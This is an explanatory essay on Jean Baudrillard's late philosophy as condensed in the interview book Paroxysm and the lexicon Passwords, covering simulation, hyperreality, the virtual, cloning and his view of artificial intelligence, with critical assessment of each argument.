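# Jean Baudrillard on the virtual and thought in Paroxysm and Passwords

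## The two books and the ideas they condense

Jean Baudrillard (1929–2007) was a French sociologist and philosopher who wrote first about consumer goods, then about the mass media, and in his last two decades increasingly about computers and virtual reality. He taught sociology at Nanterre until he retired in 1987. He published more than fifty books, according to Douglas Kellner's entry *Jean Baudrillard* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His late work centers on the claim that technology makes reality, the individual and thought disappear by carrying each of them to completion. He restated this claim in two short books for readers unfamiliar with his late work.

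*Le paroxyste indifférent* (Baudrillard and Petit, 1997) is a 203-page book of interviews with Baudrillard by the journalist Philippe Petit. Grasset published it in Paris, and Verso published Chris Turner's English translation, *Paroxysm*, in 1998. The interviews cover topics from the collapse of communism, Bosnia and Rwanda to consumer society, virtual reality and the practice of writing. Penguin Random House recommends the book both to newcomers and to readers who want Baudrillard's recent positions clarified.

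*Mots de passe* (Pauvert, 2000) is shorter still. Turner's translation, *Passwords* (Baudrillard, 2003), has sixteen entries in 92 pages. It starts with older themes of his, such as the object and symbolic exchange, moves on to the virtual and the perfect crime, and closes with an entry on thought and another called "The last word". In its blurb for *Passwords*, Verso advertises only twelve entry points, omitting randomness, chaos, the end and the last word. Verso also places the book in the spirit of the *Abécédaire*, a long filmed interview in which the philosopher Gilles Deleuze went through the alphabet. *Passwords* may also have begun on film, though Verso does not say so.

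*Paroxysm* is an interview, so Petit can object to what Baudrillard says. In the fourth chapter, which a journal reprinted as Petit and Baudrillard (2008), Petit points out that jurists such as René Cassin built new law after 1945, and asks why nobody could do the same now. Baudrillard has to answer with the cases of war criminals whom the Hague Tribunal condemns but UN soldiers decline to arrest, and of Algerian elections that a coup cancelled. These are much more concrete than his treatises. But Petit then moves on to French intellectuals, and Baudrillard never properly answers the point about Cassin. *Passwords* is a lexicon, so nobody interrupts him and he can be very brief. He defines the perfect crime as "the elimination of the real world", in the translation that the political theorist François Debrix gives in Baudrillard Now's *Volume 5. Issue 2* (2025), but he leaves out how he got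 there and most of his opponents. Both books rely on vocabulary he had developed over thirty years, and a newcomer needs about five of its terms.

### Five terms

Baudrillard uses the term "symbolic exchange" for the kind of relation he values. He drew the idea from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's work on gifts and from Georges Bataille, a writer who put spending and waste before saving, and he described it as an "uninterrupted cycle of giving and receiving". A neighbour who brings round a cake expects something back one day. If you hand her the price of the cake on the doorstep, you turn it into a purchase, and she will probably take offence. In *The Perfect Crime*, Baudrillard (1996) writes that the recipient must return the gift, "but never right away". The delay keeps the two people tied to each other, so he thinks live communication, where everything comes back at once, works against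 symbolic exchange. He had made a related complaint about television much earlier. As William Merrin explains in *The horizon of a programmed reality*, Baudrillard held that broadcasting replaces a two-way relation with signs that each viewer consumes alone, and concluded that the modern media consist in "non-communication".

The weak part of Baudrillard's argument is its premise about human nature. Kellner observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Baudrillard adopted Bataille's view that people find their real satisfaction in festivity, sacrifice and excess, and presupposed that it was true. A reader who doubts this view will feel the loss Baudrillard mourns much less.

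Baudrillard uses "simulation" to mean producing reality from models, so that the copy has no original, whereas the word ordinarily means imitating something that already exists. *Simulacra and Simulation* begins with a Jorge Luis Borges fable about an empire whose mapmakers draw a map so detailed that it covers the whole territory. Baudrillard reverses the fable, saying that the map now comes first and produces the territory. VoegelinView's *Scientism Unbound* applies this reversal to chemistry, where researchers model a reaction on a computer before anyone carries it out. The same reversal occurs when buyers choose a housing estate from computer renderings and builders then build it to match.

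For Baudrillard, the model comes before the real thing, and people no longer measure the result against anything outside the model, whether an ideal or a reality that might contradict it. The model's coming first is not enough, since builders have worked from plans for millennia. The real becomes "nothing more than operational", meaning that people ask only that it work. On this reading, the housing estate is a simulation only to the extent that its buyers have given up any idea of a good house apart from the rendering.

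The result is hyperreality, a condition in which the model counts as more real than the thing. For example, spectators at a football match look up at the big screen to find out what just happened in front of them. Baudrillard said that television supplies "the truer than true", which Merrin explains as the experience of being there without the danger or commitment. Baudrillard's favourite precursor of hyperreality is the bottle-rack that the artist Marcel Duchamp took out of ordinary use and exhibited as art. Cut off from any purpose, the rack became "more real than reality", and Baudrillard thinks the same happens to people who act out their illnesses and marriages on television.

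The phrase "reality principle" comes from Freud, who used it for the mind's reluctant acceptance of the outside world. In Baudrillard it is the rule that the world has causes, grounds and a rational order, and he thinks people impose this rule on events afterwards. After a car slides off a wet road, for example, the driver fills in the box for the cause on the insurer's form. Baudrillard calls such an explanation "phantom causality and intelligibility", and he asks how the world ever came to look orderly at all. He cites the French writer Bruno Jarrosson, who argues that if particles break the ordinary rules of identity and separateness, the real mystery is why large objects follow them. The passage works better as an image than as evidence, because physics has at least a partial answer. Large objects constantly interact with their surroundings, which suppresses quantum effects.

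Radical illusion is Baudrillard's name for the world as it appears before anybody organises it into "reality", not for an error or a fake. His best example is the night sky. Starlight takes a different number of years to arrive from each star, so a person looking up sees the stars together as they were at different times. If light travelled infinitely fast, he writes, the sky would be "an unbearable incandescence". People can see stars only because of the gap between the thing and its appearance. He extends this to everything, including one's own face, which nobody sees except in a mirror that reverses it. He introduces the idea as "one hypothesis" and concedes that the side of the world that means nothing "cannot be verified". The idea is therefore a metaphysical starting point that no observation could count against, and the persuasiveness of his later arguments depends on how persuasive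 a reader finds it.

### Artificial intelligence as a spectacle, 1990

*The Transparency of Evil* (1990) includes the essay "Xerox and Infinity", which the bibliographer Eddie Yeghiayan lists at pages 51 to 59 of James Benedict's English translation. The essay had already appeared in London as a photocopied pamphlet, *Xerox and Infinity* (Baudrillard, 1988), from a French original of 1987. Its remarks therefore date from the age of fax machines and the Minitel, the French home terminal that preceded the internet.

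*Jean Baudrillard philosopher who predicted artificial intelligence thirty years before ChatGPT*, an article in The Conversation by his recent biographers, summarises the argument. Baudrillard saw artificial intelligence as a prosthesis for the mind, like artificial limbs, heart valves and contact lenses for the body. It gives people "the spectacle of thought" while appearing to help them think or to think for them, and this lets them put off thinking indefinitely. But he thought the machine could never take pleasure in its own operations, as people do in love, music or sport.

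Baudrillard (1986) used a similar phrase earlier in *America*, where he describes people at their word processors as captivated by "the spectacle of the brain and its workings". In *Video World and Fractal Subject*, a text for the Ars Electronica festival in Austria, Baudrillard (1988) explains the motive by asking why anyone would want an intelligent machine. He answers that people either secretly doubt their own intelligence or are overwhelmed by a "monstrous and useless intelligence" and want to move it somewhere they can play with it and laugh at it. He compares this to the way citizens hand all power to politicians and then enjoy mocking them.

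Baudrillard grants that a factory machine alienates the worker, who faces it as something foreign. But alienation still leaves the worker a self. People don't face a prosthesis, such as a contact lens or a pacemaker, as something foreign. Baudrillard says that a computer terminal and its user likewise form "an integrated circuit", so the question whether one is a man or a machine no longer has an answer. He thinks this is part of the attraction, because the old problem of freedom stops coming up without having been solved.

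It is generous to say that Baudrillard predicted artificial intelligence, since the research field dates from the 1950s and companies were selling expert systems while he wrote. His subject was the user, and he noticed that watching a machine produce reasoning can feel like reasoning, which engineers had less reason to notice. His account of why people build thinking machines is weaker. He says they have either too little confidence in their intelligence or more intelligence than they can bear, and it is hard to imagine a user who would not fit one of these descriptions.

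### *The Perfect Crime*, 1995

Five years later Baudrillard tied these remarks to a theory of the world as a whole. *The Perfect Crime*, which Galilée published in French in 1995, argues that people cannot bear the world as radical illusion, so they set about making it real. They extract its meaning, remove accident and secrecy, and give everything an end and maximum efficiency. Baudrillard now calls this entire effort simulation, and says it kills the illusion "to leave an absolutely real world in its stead". The opposite of simulation is therefore illusion, and the real is one of simulation's products. He sees no shortage of reality, and compares its spread to that of an animal species whose predators have died out.

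Baudrillard writes that "the real does not disappear into illusion", and that illusion disappears into "integral reality", a reality with nothing left outside it. Kellner reverses this in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summary, where reality disappears in a world of appearance, image and illusion. His reading has some support, since Baudrillard opens with "the murder of reality" a few lines earlier. Baudrillard uses "reality" for both the world that people used to live in and the finished product that replaces it, which causes a good part of the book's difficulty.

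The crime itself is "an unconditional realization of the world by the actualization of all data". Every act and every event turns into information, and the double takes the place of what it doubles. Baudrillard illustrates this with Arthur C. Clarke's story "The Nine Billion Names of God". Tibetan monks have spent centuries writing out all the names of God, believing that the world will have served its purpose once the list is complete. They hire IBM technicians, whose computers finish the job in a few months, and as the technicians walk back down to the valley the stars go out one by one. Nobody in the story attacks the world. It ends because someone has exhausted its possibilities, and Baudrillard calls this the essence of the virtual, his name for a digitised, complete and checkable order that takes the place of the real. (Philosophers have traditionally used "virtual" for what may yet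 become actual. Here everything is actual already.)

Baudrillard's rule of thumb for this process, which he calls High Definition, is that the sharper a medium is, the less it conveys. He gives the examples of pornography, which leaves little desire because it shows sex in every detail, and digital code, which strips language of most of its meaning in the same way. His most persuasive example is the Peking Opera, where two performers evoke a wide river using only the movement of their bodies. A film studio would use tons of water and leave the audience nothing to imagine. The rule suits the theatre well, but it is much less secure as a universal law. A sharper X-ray conveys more to a doctor, and Baudrillard offers a series of parallels rather than an argument.

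For Baudrillard, artificial intelligence is the high definition of thought. He describes it as "thought at last realized", with every possibility of analysis and calculation worked out, and he expects it to narrow its users' thinking. Once people think through machines, they come to think "only what the machine can take in and process", or only when the machine prompts them. This claim about users is empirical and could be checked.

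The other part could not, because it depends on what he counts as thought. For him, thinking is "a rhetoric of forms", a play with appearances that distorts the world rather than analysing it, while the computer masters only calculation. By that definition, no calculation is thinking, however impressive it is. He does not argue against the rival view that thinking may be a kind of information processing. Someone who holds that view can accept his worry about the interface and reject his conclusion about machines.

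Baudrillard also explains why he considers this worse than the "spectacle", a term used by the Situationists, a radical French group, for a society of passive onlookers. Onlookers can still see through the show. People in the virtual order are performers in the show and have all the information, so they have nothing to unmask and no outside position from which to unmask it. He applies this to critics like himself, since denouncing the ghostliness of the media implies that an original, unmediated life exists somewhere else, which he no longer believes.

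After describing the crime at length, Baudrillard writes, "Fortunately, all this is literally impossible." He considers perfect definition unattainable, along with the fantasy of a brain that becomes a world and runs without bodies. His reason, that "there is no room for both the world and its double", restates the claim more than it supports it. His book still depends on this impossibility, because nobody could report the crime if it had succeeded. Something must therefore remain, and he finds this remainder in people, who as living and mortal beings are a trace of the world's imperfection. He also leaves open whether technology is the enemy. It may be killing the illusion of the world, or it may be that illusion's "subtle final twist", with the world amusing itself by letting people believe that they control it.

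## Paroxysm, 1997: how completion becomes disappearance

In *Present Considerations*, the fourth chapter of *Paroxysm*, Baudrillard talks with Petit and applies the argument of *The Perfect Crime*, published two years earlier, to welfare, opinion polls and television news. The chapter fills 25 of the book's 116 pages, going by the table of contents in Yeghiayan's bibliography. Rex Butler and Gerry Coulter, two Baudrillard scholars, quote short passages from the other chapters. Chapter four has almost nothing on cloning and nothing on thinking machines.

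Baudrillard makes one argument over and over in the chapter. He never lists its steps, but they are roughly these:

1. A society makes something its goal, such as communication or social inclusion.
2. Machines or institutions deliver it more and more fully.
3. Whatever used to limit or oppose the goal now looks like a fault, and the system expels it.
4. The system runs perfectly and no longer does what people wanted it for.

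Baudrillard makes the same argument about culture near the start of *Paroxysm*, in a passage quoted in Coulter's selection *80 for Eighty* (2009). He says that a culture that universalizes itself "loses its singularity and dies away". Singularity is his word for whatever fits no general system. For example, a regional cuisine loses its connection to the region when it becomes a global restaurant chain, even if the cuisine's name stays the same.

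### The social sphere with nobody in it

Baudrillard's fullest example is "the social", by which he means welfare, social work and the expert talk around them. He tells Petit that this sphere will soon be "fully realized", and that only the excluded will then remain. As the experts perfect their picture of an integrated society, everyone who doesn't fit drops out of it, starting with the homeless and the unemployed. Eventually only the sociologists and social workers are left inside, "grappling with their object", which has become virtual because it is complete. He adds a cynical history, in which society invented the social sphere as "a place to park the have-nots" and is now evicting them so that the better-off can use it as a second home.

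He doesn't explain how this happens, but we can imagine a benefits office that requires every claimant to have a fixed address, an email account and a weekly record of job applications. Its files will become complete because anyone who can't meet these requirements is left out, including the people who need benefits most.

Paroxysm briefly mentions other cases. Europe will be finished when no countries are left to belong to it. Once information circulates perfectly, "there won't be anyone left on the networks". Perfect communication arrives "when no one speaks to anyone any more". Some websites already come close to this. They offer a ready-made "Congratulations!" for a colleague's new job, then offer the colleague a ready-made "Thanks!", so the messages always get through without either person saying anything.

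"Complete" can describe an office's files or its coverage. The benefits office has complete files but doesn't cover everybody, which makes it a bad benefits office, and there is nothing paradoxical about the people it leaves out. Baudrillard could reply that institutions constantly mistake complete files for complete coverage, which is true and worth saying. But he presents this common failure as a destiny, when a better-run office could avoid it.

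He also gives no figures to support his suspicion that "flourishing social provision and galloping exclusion", which he sees side by side, are a single phenomenon. A simpler explanation is that services grow when more people need them, as hospitals do when more people are sick. He expected Europe to be built through successive exclusions, but the European Union, which had fifteen members when the book came out, has since admitted thirteen more and lost one. Even Butler, who admires Baudrillard, concedes in a review of *The Perfect Crime* and *Paroxysm* (2004) that "empirical evidence plays very little part in his work".

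### Does everything need its opposite?

In all these cases Baudrillard assumes, mostly without saying so, that a thing exists only through its limit or its opposite. Butler finds the same premise underlying *The Perfect Crime*, where the original mistake is to separate a system from its opposite "as though one is possible without the other". The argument depends on this premise, because if communication could do without silence and misunderstanding, perfecting it would simply be a good thing.

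Baudrillard comes closest to stating this premise when he and Petit discuss violence. He says that modern society has expelled violence, evil, illness, negativity and death from "its system of values", but hasn't eliminated them.

The term that remains escalates because nothing holds it in check, and "the true becomes truer than true". His best example is the art market. When critics can no longer say what makes a picture good, buyers fall back on whether it is authentic, and the signature sets the price. The expelled term also returns in a worse form. Baudrillard contrasts revolutionaries, who used violence to get something, with a hostage-taker at an infants' school in Neuilly and with Florence Rey, a quiet student who suddenly went on a murderous journey across Paris. In his view, the violence of the hostage-taker and Rey had no aim that anyone could have met, and attacked "the very principle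 of the social and the political".

The premise is very plausible for words and relationships. "Tall" would mean nothing if everyone were the same height, and a conversation needs two people who can't predict everything the other will say. The premise also has a reasonable causal version. The sociologist Michel Maffesoli, in *Jean Baudrillard: le paroxyste indifférent* (2017), gives the example of an overprotected child who can't fend off any attack. He also recalls the myth of the god Pan, who spread panic in cities that shut him out and did less harm in those that gave him a place in their rituals.

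But this only shows that some things need some exposure to what threatens them. Vaccination wiped out smallpox in the 1970s, and health did not disappear. Baudrillard might answer that health still had its opposite, because plenty of other diseases remained. That would save the premise, but it would no longer apply to any real welfare system or network, since these also have plenty of their opposites left. The premise would then rule out only a total completion that nobody has achieved, and we could learn very little from it about France in 1997.

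### People as answering machines

Baudrillard thinks viewers were already participants, though not by choice, when many people in the 1990s hoped that interactive media would make them so. Broadcasters respond to ratings and pollsters count opinions, so "we've been interactive for a long time, like it or not". He calls this "collective interpassivity" and expects the new technologies to prolong it. He says people receive a stream of demands and questions "for which they are merely the automatic answering machines". For example, a woman who takes a pollster's call can choose among four answers to a question she didn't choose and may never have considered.

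Baudrillard is more convincing when he applies this to politics than in the general theory. French taxpayers were about to pay 180 billion francs to rescue the bank Crédit Lyonnais, while the unemployed were being told to manage themselves better, like small businesses. He calls the slogan that people should ask what they can do for the state "the perfect formula for interactivity", since it transfers every problem to those on the receiving end. Similarly, shoppers at a self-service till do the cashier's job and have to explain themselves if the scanner misses an item.

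Baudrillard sees the same pattern in liberation. He says that it frees the masters from an obligation, rather than freeing the slaves, women or colonised peoples who are thought to obtain it. In his words, "the people liberated are never the ones you think". The state, for example, frees itself from its citizens by telling them to be responsible for themselves. Many would rather answer like Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's story who meets every request with "I would prefer not to".

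Baudrillard even sees the start of a "consumption strike", in which people buy less as a reflex of self-defence, without any political plan. He may be right, but people also buy less when they are short of money or afraid of losing their jobs, and he doesn't say how to distinguish a strike from these cases.

Merrin values the analysis of interactivity as an original theory of media power because it explains how responses people give freely can tie them more closely into a system. He also complains that Baudrillard had little first-hand knowledge of new media and refused to consider that they might produce real relationships. The complaint is fair, because a patient with a rare disease who finds forty others online has done more than respond to a machine, and chapter four does not account for such cases.

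### Virtuality and the double game

Baudrillard tells Petit that "the principle of virtuality is a logical extension of the reality principle". If the world has causes, as the reality principle holds, then anyone who knows them can reproduce the effects, first in an experiment and eventually on a computer. Programmers can build a flight simulator because the air over a wing follows equations, and the more of the physics they get right, the better the simulator becomes. They are taking the idea of reality as far as it will go, not denying it. Baudrillard says that "the real is what one must not consent to", and he sees no point in defending it against the virtual, since the real is an earlier stage of the same project.

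The flight simulator also counts against Baudrillard, though. Pilots who train in one can then land a real aircraft, which would be very strange if people had merely imposed causes and order on the world. He calls reality "a coherent illusion" but never explains why it coheres so well.

Baudrillard himself can't do without the real. When he says that welfare keeps improving on paper while conditions get worse, he has to appeal to "the real (if I dare use the term) state of affairs". Elena Violaris, in *One More Spiral in the Simulacrum*, finds this habit throughout his work. He needs distinctions such as inside and outside even to declare that they have collapsed. She suggests treating his concepts as tools, or reading him as fiction. That helps with the style, but whether the welfare system is shutting people out is still a question of fact.

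Petit notices a different tension, left over from *The Perfect Crime*. Baudrillard denounces the drive to define everything, yet suggests that this drive may be a ruse of the world itself. Petit asks how he lives with that tension.

Baudrillard replies that critics usually treat technology as alienation, a loss of control, whereas he prefers to suppose "that there is a double game going on". People play at mastering the world through their technologies, as they did through language long before, but the world may also be playing with them, for stakes he admits he doesn't know. He finds technology's performance "much too dazzling to be true" and thinks it may be hiding this other game. He calls this the irony of technology. He has the same doubt about thinking, and says nobody can tell "if we're thinking the world or if the world is thinking us".

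Language, which he calls our most primitive technology, makes this a little easier to understand. A speaker chooses her words to make one point, and everybody laughs at a pun she never intended. She didn't control everything her words could mean.

In a more ordinary version of the idea, systems help to cause their own downfall, and problems often come from attempts to avoid them. Coulter (2004), in an essay on reversibility, considers this Baudrillard's "one great thought". Antibiotics, for example, favour the bacteria that resist them, which natural selection can explain without a playful universe. Baudrillard makes a stronger claim, that the irony is in things themselves and not in the people who observe them. He doesn't argue for this, and he hedges it with "might" and "no doubt".

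Still, the double game means that Baudrillard is not simply lamenting a loss, since he denies that people ever had the world under control. Coulter's 2014 article illustrates this by contrasting him with Paul Virilio, a French theorist of speed whose analysis of the "cyber-world" Baudrillard praises in *Paroxysm*. Baudrillard says that writing, for Virilio, defends the old world and its slowness, and he describes his own writing as "the invention of another antagonistic world".

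Baudrillard also does not expect the virtual to prevail completely. In *Screened Out*, which Coulter also quotes, he writes that the virtual system is bound to destroy "its own conditions of possibility" as it expands. This is the completion argument again, and here it is consoling, because if perfecting a thing ruins it, perfecting the virtual should ruin it too.

It is hard to think of a result that would count against Baudrillard's account. If a technology works, he can say it is completing the world, and if it backfires, he can say the world is playing with the technology's users. Butler, who is much more sympathetic, thinks Baudrillard sometimes loses track of the double game. On page 33 of *Paroxysm*, Baudrillard asks whether virtual technologies spread uncertainty or an uncertain universe produces them. Butler answers that both are true at once, and that Baudrillard should have known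 it.

Baudrillard also laments at times, as when he tells Petit, with little playfulness, that everything is "getting inexorably worse". He answers only "It's a diagnosis" when Petit asks whether he feels regret or satisfaction in saying that society leaves no room for real violence.

### Petit and the documentary on Rwanda

Petit thinks this diagnosis leaves people with nothing to do, and asks, "Can't one learn to use information?" Baudrillard replies that he wants to see how information defeats itself, not to find its good or bad use: "It destroys the event, then it destroys itself as event." Presumably he means that coverage replaces what happened, and then more coverage replaces that. Even if he means something else, he doesn't answer Petit's question, because a theory of how information defeats itself doesn't show whether people can learn to use it well.

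Petit tries again with an example, a television documentary about the history of Rwanda that he had watched the day before. He says such films have multiplied over the past ten years, have revived something like a real debate about current conflicts, and make the forces behind a map easier to grasp. He asks whether Baudrillard leaves his readers with no way to understand the world a bit better.

Baudrillard answers that the only message of television is "I'm an image", and the only message of the Internet and computers is "I'm information, everything is information". He draws the political conclusion that empty messages suit globalization best, because it depends only on circulation, whereas universal values such as solidarity depend on content, since people have to mean something by them. An example would be people in ninety countries forwarding a clip of a burning city without knowing which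 city it is.

But he never returns to Rwanda. A viewer could learn from the film Petit watched who did what to whom, and when. A theory about television in general can't show that this viewer learned nothing. Merrin, who mostly defends Baudrillard, says that he is "uninterested in questions of media content", and his argument fails here for that reason. A book of interviews is also a medium, and he presumably expected readers to learn from its content. His own examples in the chapter are the price of the Crédit Lyonnais rescue and the police who obstructed a search of the Paris mayor's flat. People learn this kind of thing from the news, and he uses it well.

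Baudrillard is more convincing on rumour. He argues that a report seems plausible until somebody denies it, and that even then it never becomes completely false again, because people once believed it. This is part of what he calls "fractal truth". He goes too far when he extends the idea to scientific proof. His example is the biologist Jacques Benveniste, who reported that water keeps a memory of substances diluted out of it. Baudrillard regards the matter as undecidable, but the journal *Nature* sent investigators to Benveniste's laboratory in 1988, and the effect vanished once the experimenters didn't know which samples were which.

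Butler takes Baudrillard's side against Petit. He finds the interviews disappointing because Petit wants the ideas to be accessible and useful, whereas Baudrillard questions the belief that ideas are true or useful. This would be a good defence if Baudrillard had only asked questions, but he also made a claim about what television does to its viewers, and Petit, a viewer himself, had a counterexample from the day before. Baudrillard could have accepted it and kept most of what he says about television.

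## Passwords, 2000: the virtual, the clone and the end of thinking

Jon Baldwin (2004), who reviewed *Passwords*, found that thirty-nine of its ninety-two pages are blank or carry only a title, which leaves about three pages for each of the sixteen terms. Baudrillard makes most of his case against technology in "The virtual" and "The perfect crime". In the last few entries he asks what thinking might still be for.

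### The virtual

In the older philosophical sense, an acorn is virtually an oak because it may become one. Merrin explains that, for Baudrillard, the virtual now prevents the actual from happening. For example, someone who has already looked online at every room of a hotel and every shopfront on its street finds on arrival that the place matches, so he is confirming what he saw more than experiencing the trip.

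Baudrillard writes that the virtual "takes the place of the real" and is its "final solution", because it completes the world and dissolves it. In Merrin's quotation the virtual "marks" the world's dissolution, while a PopMatters review of the book prints "makes", probably by mistake. "Marks" may mean only that completion and dissolution happen together, whereas "makes" would mean that one causes the other, without explaining how.

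Baudrillard calls "virtual reality" an oxymoron because virtual things, in the older sense, aren't real yet. The phrase is also odd in his own sense of "virtual", because it names a substitute after the thing it replaces. He still uses it for a reality that is "perfectly homogenised, digitised and operationalized" (quoted in Baldwin), which he equates with hyperreality. People rank this reality above the ordinary kind because it is complete and they can check it. For example, a runner whose watch dies halfway through a run may feel that the second half didn't count.

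As in *Paroxysm*, though, the virtual replaces an earlier construction, not a solid natural world. Baudrillard writes in *Passwords* that the real "has only ever been a form of simulation", so the loss is smaller than "dissolution" suggests. If the old reality was already a model, the virtual is a tighter model that differs from it only in degree, and he would have to say how much looseness a world needs.

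In the same entry he says that "it is the virtual which thinks us", so nobody needs a subject who thinks or acts any more. He had already put this in the first person in *Impossible Exchange*, published in French in 1999: "The Internet thinks me. The Virtual thinks me." There he also describes a double he will never meet, who wanders through the networks in a universe that transcribes this one but has no relation to it. A credit file is a fair example of such a double. A lender uses software to classify an applicant from her file, and she hears only the result. But the file does have a relation to her world, since the lender can refuse her a mortgage because of it, and she can demand a correction if it lists someone else's debts.

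In *Paroxysm*, Baudrillard had wondered whether the world is thinking us, a game that people and the world both played. When the virtual thinks us, people no longer take part in the game.

### The perfect crime and the clone

"The perfect crime" is five pages long in French, and Debrix translates its main steps in Baudrillard Now. For Baudrillard, to perfect the world is to complete it, and so to give it a "final solution". Machines do this by verifying everything, until nobody has anything left to discover. Perfection also requires eliminating negative principles, including death as the opponent of life. The result is a uniform world under a "unique principle", or a "unique thought". French readers would have recognised *la pensée unique*, a term journalists used to disparage the free-market consensus of the 1990s. Baudrillard extends it from economics to every technology. Baldwin quotes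 a shorter version, in which the perfect crime destroys the other and is "the reign of the same".

Verification need not remove opposition. Many big tennis tournaments have replaced their line judges with cameras, which make more exact calls but give players nobody to argue with about them. Some spectators miss that duality between player and judge. The important duality, between the two players, remains, and better cameras will not remove it, because people verify the score so that the contest can go on.

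Baudrillard turns last to the individual, which philosophers once based on a thinking subject, or on a critical subject who acts in history. He says the individual is now an operational molecule with no destiny, which follows its code and reproduces itself forever, "always identical to itself". *Passwords* brings in cloning here, though it has no separate entry on the subject.

Cloning was a fresh subject, because Scottish researchers had announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997. In his writing on cloning from these years, Baudrillard treats sex and death as late developments in evolution. The first cells divided into more of the same, and a species that cloned itself would be going back to that. This helps explain why he thinks technology removes the antagonism between life and death, since a line of copies has no natural end. Each copy still dies, though, as Dolly did at the age of six.

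Baudrillard knew that the biology contradicted his argument about cloning. His argument in a 1981 footnote to *Simulacra and Simulation*, included in Coulter's selection *80 for Eighty*, is better than the one he made in 2000. He says there that a clone will never be the same as its original, if only because it will have had another before it. He even expected cloning to prove that nobody can master a living process by mastering its code.

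The two are consistent only if the clone in *Passwords* is a metaphor, which it probably is. Baudrillard claims in *Screened Out* that culture, work and technology trained people to be clones of one another long before any laboratory tried to clone them. On this reading, the molecule stands for a person who conforms. This complaint about modern life is familiar and often fair, but people conform to different degrees, so it can't establish that the individual is finished.

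### "Extermination" and "final solution"

Baudrillard insists on taking "exterminate" literally, as depriving something "of its own end". The word comes from the Latin *terminus*, a boundary or end. A life's own end is its death. If producers renew a television series forever, it never gets its last episode, and Baudrillard would say that they have exterminated the story. He thinks extermination could now replace death as the way things disappear.

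Baudrillard uses "final solution", the Nazis' name for the murder of Europe's Jews, for what the virtual does to the real and for what perfection does to the world. It is also the title of the cloning chapter in *The Vital Illusion*, his 2000 book of lectures, and he repeats the phrase too often for the choice to be accidental.

The association has some merit. The philosopher Theodor Adorno wrote in the 1960s that people in the camps died as specimens and no longer as individuals, which is close to losing an end of one's own. Baudrillard had also written about the genocide before, arguing in an essay on *Holocaust*, a 1978 American television drama, that the series continued the extermination. Merrin explains Baudrillard's reasoning that the drama replaced the memory of the event with a thrill, after which viewers thought they knew the truth and could forget it with a good conscience.

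That essay provides the best argument against his later vocabulary. If a drama about murdered people wears out the memory of them, then a phrase that he applies in turn to cloning, computers and reality must wear it out faster. Unlike the camps, verifying the world does not in itself kill anybody.

Baudrillard's wording also takes the place of some of his argument. "Completing the world gives it a final solution" seems to describe a catastrophe before he has shown that there is one. The sentence is much easier to doubt if we replace "a final solution" with "a complete answer".

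### The clone and artificial intelligence

Baudrillard explicitly compares cloning with artificial intelligence in *Impossible Exchange*. In Debrix's translation in *Baudrillard Now*, he calls the clone the final solution to sexuality and reproduction, and writes that "artificial intelligence is the final solution to thinking". He sees behind both the same perverse human wish to vanish, as a species into genetic sameness and as thinkers into a system where everything has a digital equivalent.

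Elsewhere in the book he explains part of how this would work. Sex becomes useless once cloning can reproduce the species, language once people can put everything into digital code, and work once automatic machines can produce enough. The machines remove the need for these activities without abolishing them, and people may carry on with them as a kind of luxury. In 1990 he thought artificial intelligence let people put off thinking, but by 1999 he thought it could remove their reason to think. This argument is more careful than the slogan about a final solution, and it could well be right about much paid work.

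An activity can lose a function without being harmed. Sexuality survived both contraception, which let people have sex without children, and artificial insemination, which let them have children without sex. Cloning differs in a way that matters to Baudrillard, because a clone has only one genetic parent, and a child is unpredictable only if it has two.

The matching claim about thinking would be that a thinker runs into things she couldn't predict, such as awkward facts, but doesn't when a machine gives her the answer. This is plausible for a student who hands in an essay written by a chatbot, but much less so for one who argues with the chatbot and gets back an objection she had never considered.

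### What "end" means

Baudrillard also includes an entry on "The end", a subject he had covered at length in *The Illusion of the End* (1992). There he argued that history would never reach a proper end and people would keep recycling old events instead. In interviews from a 1993 collection, which Coulter's selection also quotes, he calls his talk of ends "a game, a provocation", meant to make everything begin again. By catastrophe he means acceleration and excess, "not necessarily annihilation".

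The end of a thing can be its goal, the point where it stops, or its destruction. French makes it easy to move between these meanings. In Debrix's translation, Baudrillard says that to perfect the world is to "achieve" it. The French verb is presumably *achever*, which can mean either to complete a piece of work or to finish off a wounded animal.

The sliding seems to produce a contradiction in "The perfect crime". Baudrillard says that completing the world exterminates it, but also that exterminating something deprives it of its own completion. Both can be true only if there are two kinds of completion, one that people impose and one that belongs to the thing itself. For example, copying a person endlessly might complete someone's plan while denying the person copied a death of her own.

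This is coherent, but he needs to show that the imposed completion always prevents the other, and he doesn't. In the opening of *The Perfect Crime*, reproduced in Vanderbilt University's *Jean Baudrillard celebrates The Perfect Crime*, he says that a world that has become "perfectly real" will fall into total simulation, but he doesn't explain why crossing that threshold should have this effect.

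Completing an activity doesn't always end it. Aristotle pointed out that building a house is over once the house is finished, whereas someone who sees has already seen and can go on seeing. He grouped thinking with seeing. The house also remains after the builders finish. If people ever finished explaining the world, we would naturally expect the explaining to end and the world to remain.

Solutions do destroy some things. A riddle is no good once you know the answer, and noughts and crosses is not much of a game once a child works out how never to lose. In 2007 computer scientists solved English draughts, proving that perfect play on both sides leads to a draw. People still play it because no one can memorise the solution. A computer can therefore store a complete solution without spoiling the game for the people who play it.

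If the world is a riddle, as Baudrillard's idea of radical illusion implies, then completing it might spoil it, at least for anyone who learned the answer. But the word "end" gives a reader no reason to accept that idea, and without it Baudrillard's argument relies on the word's double meaning.

### Thought that nobody can trade in

Baldwin quotes Baudrillard's entry "Impossible exchange": "We are in exchange, universally." To be exchanged, a thing needs an equivalent, such as the ten pounds a paperback is worth. According to PopMatters, Baudrillard's two examples of things without an equivalent are destiny and the world. Nobody can stand outside the world to find something equivalent to it.

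If he is right, the virtual can't be the world's equivalent either, however complete it gets, and the perfect crime must fail. This is a better reason than he gave in 1995, when he said only that there was no room for both the world and its double. Baldwin also notices that Baudrillard no longer thinks buying and selling wiped out symbolic exchange, which he now says has "always been at the radical base of things". If it survived several centuries of capitalism, it has a fair chance of surviving computers too.

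Thought has no equivalent either. The economist Marc Guillaume (2009), who wrote a book with Baudrillard, quotes him as saying that thought "cannot be exchanged for either truth or reality", whereas most philosophers suppose that a good thought gets something right. Baudrillard treats thought as a gift in return for the world, and the rule of gifts is to give back more than one received. Because the world came to us unintelligible, thought should return it "a little more unintelligible", he writes in a passage of *The Perfect Crime* included in Coulter's selection. Guillaume compares this to poetry and music. A good poem about a blackbird, for example, may well leave readers less sure what a blackbird is.

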